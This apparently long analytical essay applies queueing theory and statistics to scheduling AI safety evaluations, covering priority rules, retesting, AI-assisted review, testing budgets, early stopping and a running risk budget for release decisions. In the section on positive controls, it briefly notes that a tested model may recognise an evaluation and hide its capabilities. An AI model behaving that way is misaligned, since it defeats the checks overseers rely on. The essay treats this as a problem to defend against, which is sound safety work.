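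Virtamo calls this Kleinrock's conservation theorem. It holds because teams that never sit idle while work is waiting complete ten team-weeks of work each week, whichever request they choose, so the total unfinished work at any moment doesn't depend on the order. Shortening the wait for one class must therefore lengthen it for another. The principle doesn't require Poisson arrivals. *A unifying conservation law for single-server queues* derives a similar law for much more general arrival patterns, and for teams that may interrupt their work.

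A company could therefore report 84 waiting requests or fewer than five with the same amount of work outstanding. Anyone who judges an evaluation department by the number of requests waiting will reward it for clearing small updates and leaving the flagship model until last. Under a hard gate, this only delays the flagship's release, but a manager tired of waiting may start to question the gate.

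Most requests still wait much less when the smallest go first. A course chapter, *The M/G/1 priority system*, analyzes a queue in which job lengths vary continuously around an average of 1, with waits measured in the same units. At a load of 0.95, putting the shortest jobs first cuts the average wait from 19 to 5.26, and more than 95% of jobs wait less than they would in order of arrival. But a job ten times the average length waits about 373.

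Allowing interruptions would strengthen the effect. If a minor request could interrupt a major evaluation, and the teams could later resume exactly where they left off, minor requests would hardly wait, but major ones would take 11.2 weeks from submission to verdict instead of 9.6. However, evaluators, like the benchmark jobs in Red Hat's setup, often cannot resume this way, and repeating work would increase the load.

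Testing time alone is a poor guide to priority if some delays cause much greater losses than others. To account for both, the c-mu rule ranks requests by *c* × μ, where *c* is the loss from a week's delay and μ (mu) is 1 divided by the testing time. The teams therefore start with the work that prevents the most loss from delay per unit of their time.

Requests A and B are next to each other in the queue. A takes *a* weeks to test and costs *c*A for each week of delay; B takes *b* weeks and costs *c*B. Testing A first delays B by *a* weeks, which costs *c*B × *a*. Testing B first delays A by *b* weeks, which costs *c*A × *b*. A should therefore go first if *c*A/*a* is greater than *c*B/*b*. Any order that breaks this rule contains a neighbouring pair that the company could swap to save money.

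Suppose that a week's delay costs $40,000 for a major request, $5,000 for a medium one and $1,000 for a minor one. Dividing by team-weeks gives $2,500, $1,250 and $4,000, so the order is minor, major, medium. Adding up the cost over all requests gives these weekly totals:

| Order | Delay cost per week |
|---|---|
| Minor, major, medium (c-mu rule) | about $51,000 |
| First come, first served | about $76,000 |
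| Smallest first | about $86,000 |
| Largest first | about $104,000 |

With these delay costs, evaluating the smallest requests first does worse than using no priorities. A major request takes 64 times as much work as a minor one, so it should go first only if its delay costs more than 64 times as much per week. Few flagship models would meet that test against an urgent safeguard fix, but they might easily meet it against a cosmetic update of the same size as the fix. Giving every minor request the same priority would ignore this difference.

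The simple rule assumes that each further week of delay does the same harm, which is often wrong. When a jailbreak is spreading, for instance, each week of delay does more harm than the last. *LookAhead* (2026), which studies delay costs that change with time, cites a paper by Buyukkoc, Varaiya and Walrand on the simple rule and one by Van Mieghem on a generalised version. The generalised rule uses how much harm further delay would do now, so a request moves up the ranking as that harm grows.

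According to *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025), the generalised rule is optimal in the limit of a very busy queue. The paper proposes a refinement that does well in simulations, but shows that it can also fail. If two types of request need the same testing time and have the same rising delay cost, but arrive at different rates, the company should test them in order of arrival, which the refined rule does not do. For an evaluation department, this matters less than getting *c* roughly right, which requires someone to estimate the harm of going a week without a better safeguard.

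### Failed tests and the retesting loop

The calculations so far count each request once, but a model that fails needs retesting after repair. If models fail a fraction *f* of evaluations, and each failure leads to a full retest with the same chance of failure, the average request needs 1/(1 − *f*) evaluations. With one failure in ten, the average is 1.11 evaluations, which raises the load from 0.9 to 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.0. At that load the queue has no steady state, even though the number of new requests has not changed.

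The queue is stable only if the failure rate is below the share of capacity that was spare before any retests. The failure rate must therefore be below 10% at a load of 0.9, and below 20% at a load of 0.8. The wait grows well before the failure rate reaches this limit. At a load of 0.9, if retests arrive in the queue much as new requests do, a failure rate of 5% doubles the average wait from 4.0 to 8.0 weeks.

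Better tests find more faults, which leads to more retests, so improving a test can overload a busy evaluation department. Managers who see the backlog grow after adopting a new test may conclude that the test is too slow, when the growth comes from retesting the unsafe models it catches.

Limiting retests to the repair and whatever it might have affected shortens waits considerably. If a retest takes half as much work as the original evaluation, one failure in ten raises the load to 0.95 instead of 1.0, and the average wait is a little over eight weeks. This saves work only if the repair has not changed the model's behaviour in areas the retest skips. A later section covers how much testing is enough.

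When retests overload the teams, the priority rule determines which queues keep growing. Under smallest first, with one failure in ten and full retests, minor and medium requests together produce a load of about 0.56, so their queues remain stable. Only the queue of major requests grows without limit. A company could therefore see stable waiting times for most of its releases while the waits for its largest models kept growing.

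### When AI assistance lengthens the queue

To reduce a backlog, evaluators could have an AI system draft test reports or search long transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour, with a person checking the result. Bartolucci and Vivo modelled this arrangement for offices in general. Using the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, they found that the average wait can become longer even when the average task becomes shorter.

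In one model, a person spends a fixed time reviewing each AI draft. Most drafts then need no more attention, but in some the reviewer misses an error, and the task later returns as time-consuming extra work. The average time per task may still fall, but the times vary more, which lengthens queues.

The paper's main example compares tasks that average one hour by hand and 0.85 hours with AI assistance. The manual times are fairly regular (*c*² = 0.10). The AI-assisted times vary more (*c*² = 1.25) because most tasks take half an hour of review but 15% need a long correction. When tasks arrive at 0.5 per hour, the average wait is 0.55 hours with manual work and 0.71 hours with AI. At 0.9 per hour, manual work has the longer wait, at 5.0 hours compared with 3.1 for AI. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks per hour.

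AI assistance therefore helps most where people are already close to overload, because in that situation even a small saving in average time frees a large share of the spare capacity. The general condition for a shorter wait is

(1 + *c*AI²) / (1 + *c*manual²) < (manual time / AI time)² × (1 − AI load) / (1 − manual load).

The left side is the increase in unevenness, and the right side is the largest increase that the time saving can offset. For an evaluation department at a load of 0.9, the time saving may well outweigh the added unevenness, but the paper's figures are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured these quantities for safety evaluations.

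AI can stabilise an overloaded department's queue only if the total human time per task with AI, including review and expected corrections, is less than the time the task takes by hand, and enough tasks use AI to bring the load below 1. If 1.1 one-hour tasks arrive per hour and AI reduces the human time to 0.85 hours, the company must route at least 61% of tasks through AI, and slightly more to keep the wait bearable. Once arrivals reach about 1.18 an hour, even using AI for every task won't stabilise the queue. The speed of the AI's first draft doesn't affect this calculation.

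Bartolucci and Vivo's model fits safety evaluation poorly in one important respect, because they count a missed error as work that comes back to the same team. A danger missed in a released AI model may never return to the evaluators as a task. It may harm the public instead, or nobody may trace the harm to the AI model. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that measurements will understate the burden of using AI if the consequences fall on someone else. A company that measured only its evaluators' hours could therefore satisfy the condition for relieving overload by missing more dangers.

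The model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. Each reviewer weighs the loss from a missed error against the delay that further checking causes for everyone else in the queue. In one example, a riskier mix of drafts raised the load from 0.50 to 0.62. Reviewers at the lower load passed a draft unchecked if they thought the chance of error was below 11%. At the higher load, that threshold rose to 33%, so they skipped more drafts even though errors had become more common.

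This skipping is rational in the model, but it depends on the loss assigned to a missed error. If reviewers counted the full harm of an unsafe release, the threshold would be close to zero in almost any queue. They may, however, count only the extra work a mistake makes for their own department. A hard gate should forbid skipping outright, although it can't easily detect reviewers who read faster on busy days.

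### One pool or several queues

All the waits calculated for the running example assume that ten teams work together on one request. If each team worked alone on its own request, the average wait would probably be shorter, about 3 weeks by a standard approximation (there is no exact formula for this case). But a major request would then take one team 16 weeks to test, so its verdict would arrive after about 19 weeks instead of 5.6. Most companies will fall between the two, because ten teams cannot usefully share a one-hour job and a sensible manager would assign more than one team to a flagship model.

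Dividing the teams into separate queues lengthens waits. Suppose the company splits its ten teams into two groups of five, each with its own queue and half the requests. Each group's load is still 0.9, but every evaluation takes twice as long, and the average wait doubles to 8.0 weeks. Part of the increase occurs because one group can run out of work while the other has a backlog, which a shared queue would prevent.

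Reserving teams for minor requests has a similar problem. These requests bring one team-week of work a week, so a single reserved team would have a load of exactly 1. If the company reserves two teams, the other eight have 8 team-weeks of work a week, and their load is also exactly 1. In either case, one of the queues never settles to a stable length. Giving minor requests priority in the common queue cuts their wait to 0.45 weeks without reserving any teams.

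A company cannot pool its specialists in this way. In the running example, the two biology teams have a load of 2.5/2 = 1.25, and reordering their work cannot reduce it. Major and medium requests need a biology verdict, so under a hard gate they wait in the biology queue however quickly the other tests finish.

Training one more team in biology would be enough to stabilise the queue. If that team did only biology work, the biology load would fall to 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83, and the remaining seven teams would have 6.5 team-weeks of work, a load of 0.93. Letting the newly trained team do either kind of work as needed would be better still.

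### Evidence that expires in the queue

Because test results go out of date, a long wait can create more work. If a company runs its cyber tests in March but the biology team is busy until August, it may have to repeat some of the cyber tests before the verdict. Repeating tests lengthens the queue, so more results expire. The early tests used for triage can expire too. If the company ran them at submission and trusted the results for 12 weeks, about 6% of requests in the running example would need them again before full testing began.

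*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a company report on software that approves the actions of AI agents, considers the same problem for approvals that wait in a queue. Its queueing proposals are untested, and checking an agent's next action is a much smaller job than evaluating a model, but two of its rules apply well to model releases. The first is that the system must check again after the wait that the evidence still holds. The second is that a missed deadline must never count as approval, though a request whose review is incomplete by then may be deferred, rejected or passed to someone more senior.

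A company can also reduce the waste by running the tests whose results expire soonest as late as possible, ideally just before the verdict, and by not starting one specialism's work months before another can begin. Wang warns that always taking the request with the earliest deadline first can leave requests not marked urgent waiting indefinitely, and suggests reserving some capacity for old cases. That reserve would have to be small in a department that has only a tenth of its time to spare.

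A department whose load stays above 1 has to find more capacity, accept fewer requests, or spend less time on each, because better ordering alone cannot stop its backlog from growing.

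## How much testing each request should get

Testing each request for less time shortens the queue but raises the miss probability, *m*, the chance that an unsafe model passes its tests. To balance queue length against *m*, a scheduler needs to know how quickly *m* falls with more testing.

### What a clean result rules out

Many tests repeat one kind of trial, for example by sending a model several hundred requests for help with something dangerous. Suppose that an unsafe model gives a harmful answer in a fraction *q* of these trials, and that the trials are independent. The model gets through one trial with probability 1 − *q*, so it gets through *n* of them with probability

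*m* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 1%, the miss probability is 37% after 100 trials and just under 5% after 299.

Evaluators don't know the failure rate *q* in advance, but a clean result makes high values implausible. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *q* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* trials without a failure, evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that *q* is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

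The number of trials therefore matters even when every one succeeds. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, point out that ten safe landings in ten simulated attempts and 200 in 200 both give a success rate of 100%. By the exact version of the rule, the first result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and the second with a rate of up to 1.5%. A run with no failures on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, puts the failure rate below 0.57%, which allows up to 5,700 harmful answers per million such requests.

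### Faults too rare for a benchmark

How far should a clean result change an evaluator's mind? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses under a fixed testing budget. In the main example, the worse hypothesis is that the model gives harmful answers at rate *q*, and the better one is that it does so half as often. A clean result multiplies the odds on the worse hypothesis by

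[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and a *q* of 1%, this factor is about 0.07. An evaluator who began with even odds would give the worse hypothesis a 7% chance after a clean result. With a *q* of 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the chance is still 44%. When harm is this rare, a clean result is likely under both hypotheses, so it does little to help the evaluator tell them apart.

Kaur calculates how many clean, independent prompts an evaluator needs:

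| Aim | *q* = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds on the worse hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Miss probability below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight have enough prompts to bring the miss probability below 5% at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none has enough at 1 in 1,000. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model has the fault once the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any weapons risk is that rare, since nobody has reliable measurements. But developers worry most about very rare faults that could do enormous harm, and adding more prompts to look for those is a poor use of evaluators'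 time.

How much evidence to require depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. If it is *L* times as bad, release makes sense once the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to *L*. With *L* at 100 and even odds at the start, the tests must cut the odds 100-fold. At the 2% prior used earlier, the odds start at 1 to 49, so roughly halving them is enough. If *L* is 10,000, the same prior requires a 200-fold cut. Because a low prior can greatly reduce the testing required, an overly optimistic one can lead to an unsafe model being released after too little testing.

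Kaur also argues that finding no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than finding one. With 520 prompts and a *q* of 1%, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence. Both results point towards safety in this case, because the worse hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers and the better one predicts between two and three. The order reverses for rare harm: when *q* is 1 in 10,000, one harmful answer carries about 26 times as much evidence as none. A harmful answer that evaluators can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of it, whereas no number of clean trials can prove that it isn't.

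Skilled red-teaming can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses do at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together cut the odds less than eightfold. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a failed attack can be weak evidence of safety even when the attack usually succeeds against unsafe models.

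To measure the first of these rates, evaluators need a positive control, meaning a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Even a good control may overstate the rate if the model under test can recognise an evaluation and hide what it can do.

Evaluators can easily overcount independent trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last, has run one trial. Benchmark prompts also come in families of similar wording. If each family has 25 prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur found that prompts in two leading benchmarks resembled one another more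 than three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' messages, though the benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than testing one. If two models have harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a developer who runs 520 prompts on each has a 23% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires about 3,700 prompts per model. Developers who use relative assessments to save time should not treat "no significant difference" as proof that a new model is as safe as the old one.

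### Dividing team-days between models

If a team runs the same number of independent trials every day, the miss probability falls along a curve that is very close to

*m* = e^(−*k* × *t*),

where *t* is the number of team-days and *k* is the detection rate per team-day. A fault that appears in 1 trial in 1,000, for a team that runs 100 trials a day, gives a *k* of 0.1. The first day then finds about a tenth of such faults, the second a tenth of those remaining, and so on. Search theory, which grew out of the hunt for submarines in the Second World War, uses the same curve for the chance that a searcher misses a target.

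The scheduler's problem is to divide a fixed total of team-days among the waiting models so as to minimise the sum of

*H* × *p* × e^(−*k* × *t*),

where *H* is the harm a model would do if unsafe and *p* is the prior chance that it is unsafe. One more team-day on a model lowers its term by about *H* × *p* × *k* × e^(−*k* × *t*). If that reduction is larger for one model than for another, the scheduler can lower the total by moving some effort from the second to the first. In the best division, the reduction is therefore equal for every model that gets any testing, and no larger for a model that gets none.

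Take two models with priors of 0.20 and 0.05, equal harm, a detection rate of 0.1 and 40 team-days to share. The reductions are equal when the first model gets ln(0.20/0.05)/0.1 ≈ 13.9 more team-days than the second, which means 26.9 and 13.1. If the company releases whatever passes, the expected number of unsafe releases under this and other divisions is:

| Division | Riskier model (team-days) | Safer model (team-days) | Expected unsafe releases |
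|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 26.9 | 13.1 | 0.027 |
| In proportion to the priors | 32 | 8 | 0.031 |
| Equal | 20 | 20 | 0.034 |
| Everything on the riskier model | 40 | 0 | 0.054 |

The riskier model is four times as likely to be unsafe but gets only about twice the effort, because each extra day of testing it reveals less than the day before. If fewer than 13.9 team-days are available in total, the riskier model should get all of them.

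The division depends on the logarithm of the priors, so rough estimates add little risk. If the true prior of the riskier model is 0.10 instead of 0.20, the best division changes by about 3.5 team-days, and keeping the division based on 0.20 raises the remaining risk by 6%. Harm enters the formula in the same way, so if the safer model would do four times as much harm as the riskier one, the two should get equal shares.

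Suppose the detection rate *k* for the safer model drops to 0.02, making its faults five times as hard to find. The best division then gives that model only 8.4 team-days, fewer than before, because each day of testing reduces its risk so little. Its chance of being an unsafe release is still 4.2%, and the total risk nearly doubles to 0.051. The formula gives the best use of the team-days but does not show that the result is safe enough to release. For a model whose faults are hard to find, a hold or a restricted release may be better than any feasible amount of testing.

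The curve also assumes that each day of testing has the same chance of finding whatever remains. If the tests all miss the same kind of problem, this assumption fails and *m* levels off well above zero.

### Choosing the next trial

The same problem arises within a single evaluation, where a system is more likely to fail in some scenarios than in others and some failures matter more. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested methods for choosing the next trial of an AI agent that handled airline bookings. They replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios as if each method were choosing live. They scored failures from 1 point for a lookup to 5 points for an irreversible action.

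The method, a form of Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. Before each trial, it draws a random value from every distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets run. The full version also predicts failure rates from features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment.

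With only 50 trials, this method collected 86% of the points available to someone who knew every result beforehand, whereas running all scenarios equally often collected 25%. It used 2.8% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34% under equal testing. Most of the gain came from simply taking severity and past failures into account, since a much simpler rule, which usually picks the scenario with the highest score times observed failure rate, reached 82%. By 700 trials, all the adaptive methods were above 99%.

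These results apply only partly to safety evaluation. Failures were common in the paper's trials, with its figures implying that more than 40% failed under equal allocation. The method also earns points each time the same scenario fails again, although one reproducible catastrophic fault is usually enough to stop a release. For a release decision, evaluators would do better to count distinct serious faults. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than safe.

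### Stopping early

A test of fixed length wastes time if the answer is clear halfway through. But evaluators who check the results repeatedly and release at the first favourable result will make more mistakes than they intend. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing at each of ten independent checks, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that if the chance of passing stays above some fixed minimum at every check, a false release eventually becomes certain.

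An e-process avoids the problem by treating evidence as winnings in a fair or unfavourable game. Suppose that a model counts as unsafe if it fails in at least 1% of trials. The evaluators start with a balance of 1, multiply it by 0.995/0.99 (about 1.005) after each clean trial, and halve it after each failure. If the model fails exactly 1% of the time, the expected balance stays the same from one trial to the next. If it fails more often, the expected balance falls. The evaluators can check the balance as often as they like, stop when they like, and release the model if the balance reaches 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that an unsafe model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that balance.

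In this example, the account reaches 20 after 595 clean trials, about twice the 299 that a fixed test requires. A single failure ends the fixed test, but here evaluators may continue, and each failure adds about 138 clean trials to the number required. Early stopping doesn't remove the evidential ceiling. If unsafe means failing in 1 trial in 10,000, and evaluators bet on half that rate, they still need about 60,000 clean trials.

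A repaired model is a new model, so its account must start again at 1. If evaluators allow a 5% chance of error in every round, the total chance of error over several rounds of repair can exceed 5%. They can keep the total below 5%, however many rounds there are, by allowing 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second and so on. Each round then needs 138 more clean trials than the one before.

Cho and Sun apply the idea to a program that writes code, tests it and tries again, up to ten times per task. Before each release decision, their method compares the latest test score with a pool of high scores from past wrong programs. A score adds much to the account only if it is unusually high even for that pool. The guarantee limits the chance of releasing anything on tasks the system cannot reliably solve, and it holds as long as new wrong programs don't tend to score higher than those in the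 pool.

The evaluation used 178 programming tasks, each with 30 tests that the system could see and 70 hidden ones to determine whether a program was correct. With the error limit set at 10%, the method released nothing on the 30 tasks where the system never produced a correct program, and it released a program on 77% of the other 148. On the 30 unsolved tasks, a rule that released when the code-writing model seemed confident made a false release 77% of the time, and one that waited for stable scores did so 23% of the time. Zero errors in 30 tasks is encouraging, but by the rule of three it is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

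One of their examples shows how the guarantee can fail. On a pattern-matching task, the system kept producing wrong programs that passed 97% of the visible tests. Each attempt multiplied the account by about 1.185, bringing it to 5.5 after ten attempts, short of the 10 needed for release. At that rate, the system would have released a wrong program after four more attempts. The repeated scores added little new evidence, because the same weakness in the tests produced each one. Evaluators who rerun a benchmark on an unchanged model face the same risk.

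Searching for hidden weak spots also requires a minimum number of test cases before a system can pass. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor who chooses each test case based on earlier results. The auditor separately tracks the evidence that the system has a weak spot, meaning a group of inputs on which it scores below a threshold, and the evidence that the search will not find one. The auditor can fail the system as soon as the evidence of a weak spot is strong enough, but cannot pass it before running an agreed number of cases, because a search that has found nothing so far might succeed on the next attempt. Zhou and colleagues prove that before that point, no valid test has a better chance of correctly passing a system than of wrongly passing one.

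Early stopping saves time mainly on bad models. A good model uses its full testing allowance, so if most submitted models are safe, audits that can stop early are unlikely to shorten a company's queue by much.

In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weak spot was could reach a verdict after 15 to 25 cases, but auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weak spot. A reader could easily take a pass as proof of safety, when it shows only that the system passed that particular audit. The experiments looked only for weak spots covering at least 5% of inputs, and the catastrophic faults that concern developers most are far rarer than that.

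The Bayesian alternative from Jiang and Yang matches the scheduler's verdicts more directly. After each simulated landing, it updates the probability that the controller meets a required success rate. It approves the controller if that probability is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the probability is below a lower one, and otherwise continues testing. The verdict depends on the prior and the simulated conditions, so a controller that passes in light winds may still be unsafe in strong ones.

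### When the queue shortens the tests

These methods assume that evaluators decide how long to test, but a backlog and pressure to meet launch dates may force them to test for less time than they would choose. Outside testers have complained of getting days instead of weeks. In the example with 40 team-days, cutting the total to 20 raises the expected number of unsafe releases from 0.027 to 0.074, even if the scheduler divides the remaining time as well as possible.

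Managers can miss this entirely if they judge by waiting times. Suppose every request in the running example has a 2% chance of being unsafe and full tests miss a quarter of unsafe models. The company handles 273 requests a year, catches about 4.1 unsafe models and releases 1.4. If the number of requests doubles and managers halve the length of every test, the load stays at 0.9, and the average wait falls from 4.0 weeks to 2.0 because each evaluation is shorter. But on the exponential curve, halving the effort raises the miss probability from 25% to 50%. The company now catches about 5.5 unsafe models a year, which looks like progress, as do the shorter waits. But it also releases about 5.5, four times as many as before.

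*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes this trap for human review in general. An institution responds to the errors it detects, while the number it misses can grow unnoticed. Naito argues that reviewers end up approving material without real scrutiny once the workload, meaning the number of items times the effort each needs, stays above their capacity. If the workload grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The model is untested, and Naito had in mind patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit. An AI developer, unlike those institutions, can reduce the number of requests it makes.

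There is some evidence that people review less well when they have less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions gave them less time for each application. Afterwards they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

The closest parallel to a launch date may be the deadline for approving a medicine. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved shortly before its deadlines had more safety problems later. The agency disputed the analysis, so the study is a weak basis for estimating how much harm deadlines cause. The comparison is also loose. Drug reviewers mostly assess trials that the manufacturer has already completed, so a deadline shortens their reading and checking. AI evaluators produce much of the evidence themselves,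 so a deadline can also cut short their experiments. However, a developer can usually move its own launch date.

Problems that appear after release are an unreliable measure of how careful a review was. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of medicines approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, found no change over time in the share later withdrawn from the market. Yet reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107%. One possible explanation is that monitoring after approval improved while review before approval became less strict. The withdrawal figures alone can't rule this out.

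A company could measure its miss probability more directly by occasionally placing a known dangerous model, or positive control, in the queue without telling the evaluators. If they catch it in a quiet month and miss it in a busy one, the backlog is probably weakening the tests, though estimating by how much would take many such trials. The controls also use capacity. In the running example, one medium-sized control every 13 weeks would raise the load from 0.90 to 0.93 and the average wait from 4.0 weeks to about 5.9.

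## Keeping a long-run limit on unsafe releases

A backlog makes unsafe releases more likely only if someone responds by testing less. A company can forbid reduced testing with a hard gate, or permit it within limits with a risk budget.

### What each rule limits

Under a hard gate with fixed tests, a request carries the same risk wherever it stands in the queue, so scheduling changes only delays. This assumes the load is below 1 and that evaluators neither rush nor rely on expired results.

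Wang's proposed scheduler for AI agents' actions enforces this separation mathematically. A variable marks each step as eligible (1) or ineligible (0). The scheduler can select only eligible steps, no matter how much weight it gives to reducing waiting, missed deadlines or wasted preparation. For model releases, a step would become eligible once the model had passed its required tests.

A hard gate does not limit the total number of unsafe releases, even when every released model has passed it. At the earlier rate of one unsafe release per 200 requests, the company in the running example releases about 1.4 unsafe models a year. If it doubles both its requests and its evaluators, it releases 2.7 a year.

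A weekly risk budget limits the expected total risk and lets the scheduler decide where testing is worth the capacity it uses. Some models may then be released with little or no testing, so scheduling affects safety directly. Developers already do something similar when they let models below a compute threshold skip the assessments for dangerous capabilities, though none is known to keep a running total of the risk it accepts that way.

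With a budget per release, a company could offset a risky model by releasing trivial ones. If the budget is 0.02 per release, a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe exceeds it by 0.08. Four harmless fine-tunes, each using none of its 0.02, would bring the average back to the limit. The rest of this section therefore uses a weekly budget, which does not grow with the number of releases.

### A running account of risk

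Engineers who design communication networks have a standard way to enforce such limits. A radio transmitter may have to keep its average power below some level, but it can briefly exceed that level if it uses less power at other times. *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization* (2010) turns this limit into a virtual queue, a number that rises when the transmitter uses more than its average allowance and falls when it uses less. A risk budget has the same form, with expected unsafe releases in place of power.

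Call the number *Q*. At the end of each week, the scheduler updates it:

new *Q* = max(*Q* + estimated risk − budget, 0).

The estimated risk is the sum of *p* × *m* (prior chance times miss probability) over the week's releases. The queue *Q* is more like a debt, measured in expected unsafe releases, than a line of waiting requests.

The link between the debt and the limit takes three lines to prove, as Neely (2014) shows in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*. The new *Q* is never less than *Q* + risk − budget, so a week's risk is at most the budget plus that week's increase in *Q*. Add up these inequalities over *T* weeks. All the intermediate values of *Q* cancel, which leaves

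total estimated risk ≤ budget × *T* + final *Q* − starting *Q*.

If the debt *Q* starts at zero, the total risk accepted exceeds the total budget by at most the final value of *Q*. With a budget of 0.02 a week and a *Q* of 0.4 after a year, the company has accepted at most 0.02 × 52 + 0.4 = 1.44 expected unsafe releases.

The proof uses no probability. *Universal Scheduling for Networks with Arbitrary Traffic, Channels, and Mobility* (Neely, 2010) states the inequality for any sequence of events and decisions, so it holds even if requests surge or an opponent picks their order. The inequality alone doesn't limit unsafe releases, because it also holds for a company that releases everything untested, whose *Q* grows week after week. It becomes a useful limit once the company also has a rule that keeps *Q* small.

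The zero in the formula prevents the company from building up credit. If it releases nothing for a year, the account stays at zero and the unused 1.04 does not carry over. Without that floor, the company could accumulate unused allowance for years and use it all in a month.

### Choosing each week's action

Drift-plus-penalty is a rule for keeping *Q* small without giving up more value than necessary. Each week, the scheduler scores every available action as

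*V* × value − *Q* × risk

and takes the action with the highest score. *V* is a positive number that the company fixes in advance. While *Q* is low, value dominates the score. As the debt grows, the same risk counts for more, until safer actions win.

The name comes from the derivation. Neely measures the debt by *Q*²/2, which grows faster than *Q* itself, and calls the change in that quantity from one week to the next the drift. Squaring the update formula shows that

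drift ≤ ½ × (risk − budget)² + *Q* × (risk − budget).

The penalty is whatever the user wants to minimise, here the value the company forgoes. The scheduler chooses the action that minimises *Q* × risk − *V* × value, which is the score above with its sign reversed. It can ignore *Q* × budget because it is the same for every action, and the squared term because it never exceeds a fixed constant.

The scheduler needs to know the current debt and the current value and risk of each option, but it doesn't need a forecast of future requests. If several requests arrive in one week, their scores add up, so the scheduler can consider each separately unless they compete for the same evaluators. If they do, it must find the best combination of tests that the available teams can run, which may be hard to do exactly. *Stability and Capacity Regions or Discrete Time Queueing Networks* (2010) allows for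 this by letting the scheduler take any action whose score is within a fixed amount of the best.

The real backlog can enter the score in the same way. Each type of evaluation work has its own queue, measured in team-weeks, and the score gains

backlog × (team-weeks completed − team-weeks added).

A long biology queue then shifts the rule toward assigning biologists to old requests and away from sending them new ones. With *V* at zero and no virtual queue, only this term remains, and the rule becomes MaxWeight, an older method that aims only to keep queues stable. Team-weeks and expected unsafe releases are different units, so someone also has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

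Because testing a model adds work to a queue and releasing it untested does not, the backlog term raises the relative score of releasing without tests when the queue is long. The debt eventually offsets this effect, but only after the debt has grown further. The company therefore reduces some of its backlog by accepting more risk. With a hard gate, the same shortage would have delayed releases instead.

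### A hold keeps the debt bounded

Suppose that the scheduler can always hold a request, and that holding has no value and no risk. Its score is then zero, so the scheduler never takes an action with a negative score. Whatever it does take must satisfy

risk ≤ *V* × value / *Q*.

Once *Q* exceeds *V* × (largest weekly value) / budget, every action that can still win has a risk below the budget, and the debt falls. It can only rise from below that level, by at most one week's risk less the budget. So if it starts below the level, *Q* never exceeds

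*V* × (largest weekly value) / budget + (largest weekly risk) − budget.

This argument also survives the backlog term, provided that a hold adds no evaluation work.

Neely's 2010 paper describes something similar to both the hold and the bound. It assumes that in every situation some action respects the limits, such as an "idle" action that admits no new data to the network. In one network model, where the controller can turn traffic away, Neely proves that a link's virtual queue stays below a constant plus a term proportional to *V*. From this he derives a limit that holds over any stretch of time. The equivalent for releases is that, over any run of weeks, total estimated risk is at most the budget for those weeks plus the largest possible *Q*.

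Holding a request for a better safeguard carries risk because the old safeguard stays in use. Suppose the old safeguard adds 0.03 a week to expected harm, counted in the same units as unsafe releases, and no available action brings the total below that. With a budget of 0.02 a week, the debt grows by at least 0.01 every week whatever the scheduler does. The inequality for total risk still holds, but it now gives only a weak guarantee. The company then has to shut something down or admit that it cannot meet its budget.

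The bound also doesn't limit how long requests wait, so a scheduler can keep the debt low by holding them for months. Whether they ever get a verdict depends on the load, as it does under a hard gate.

### One request a week

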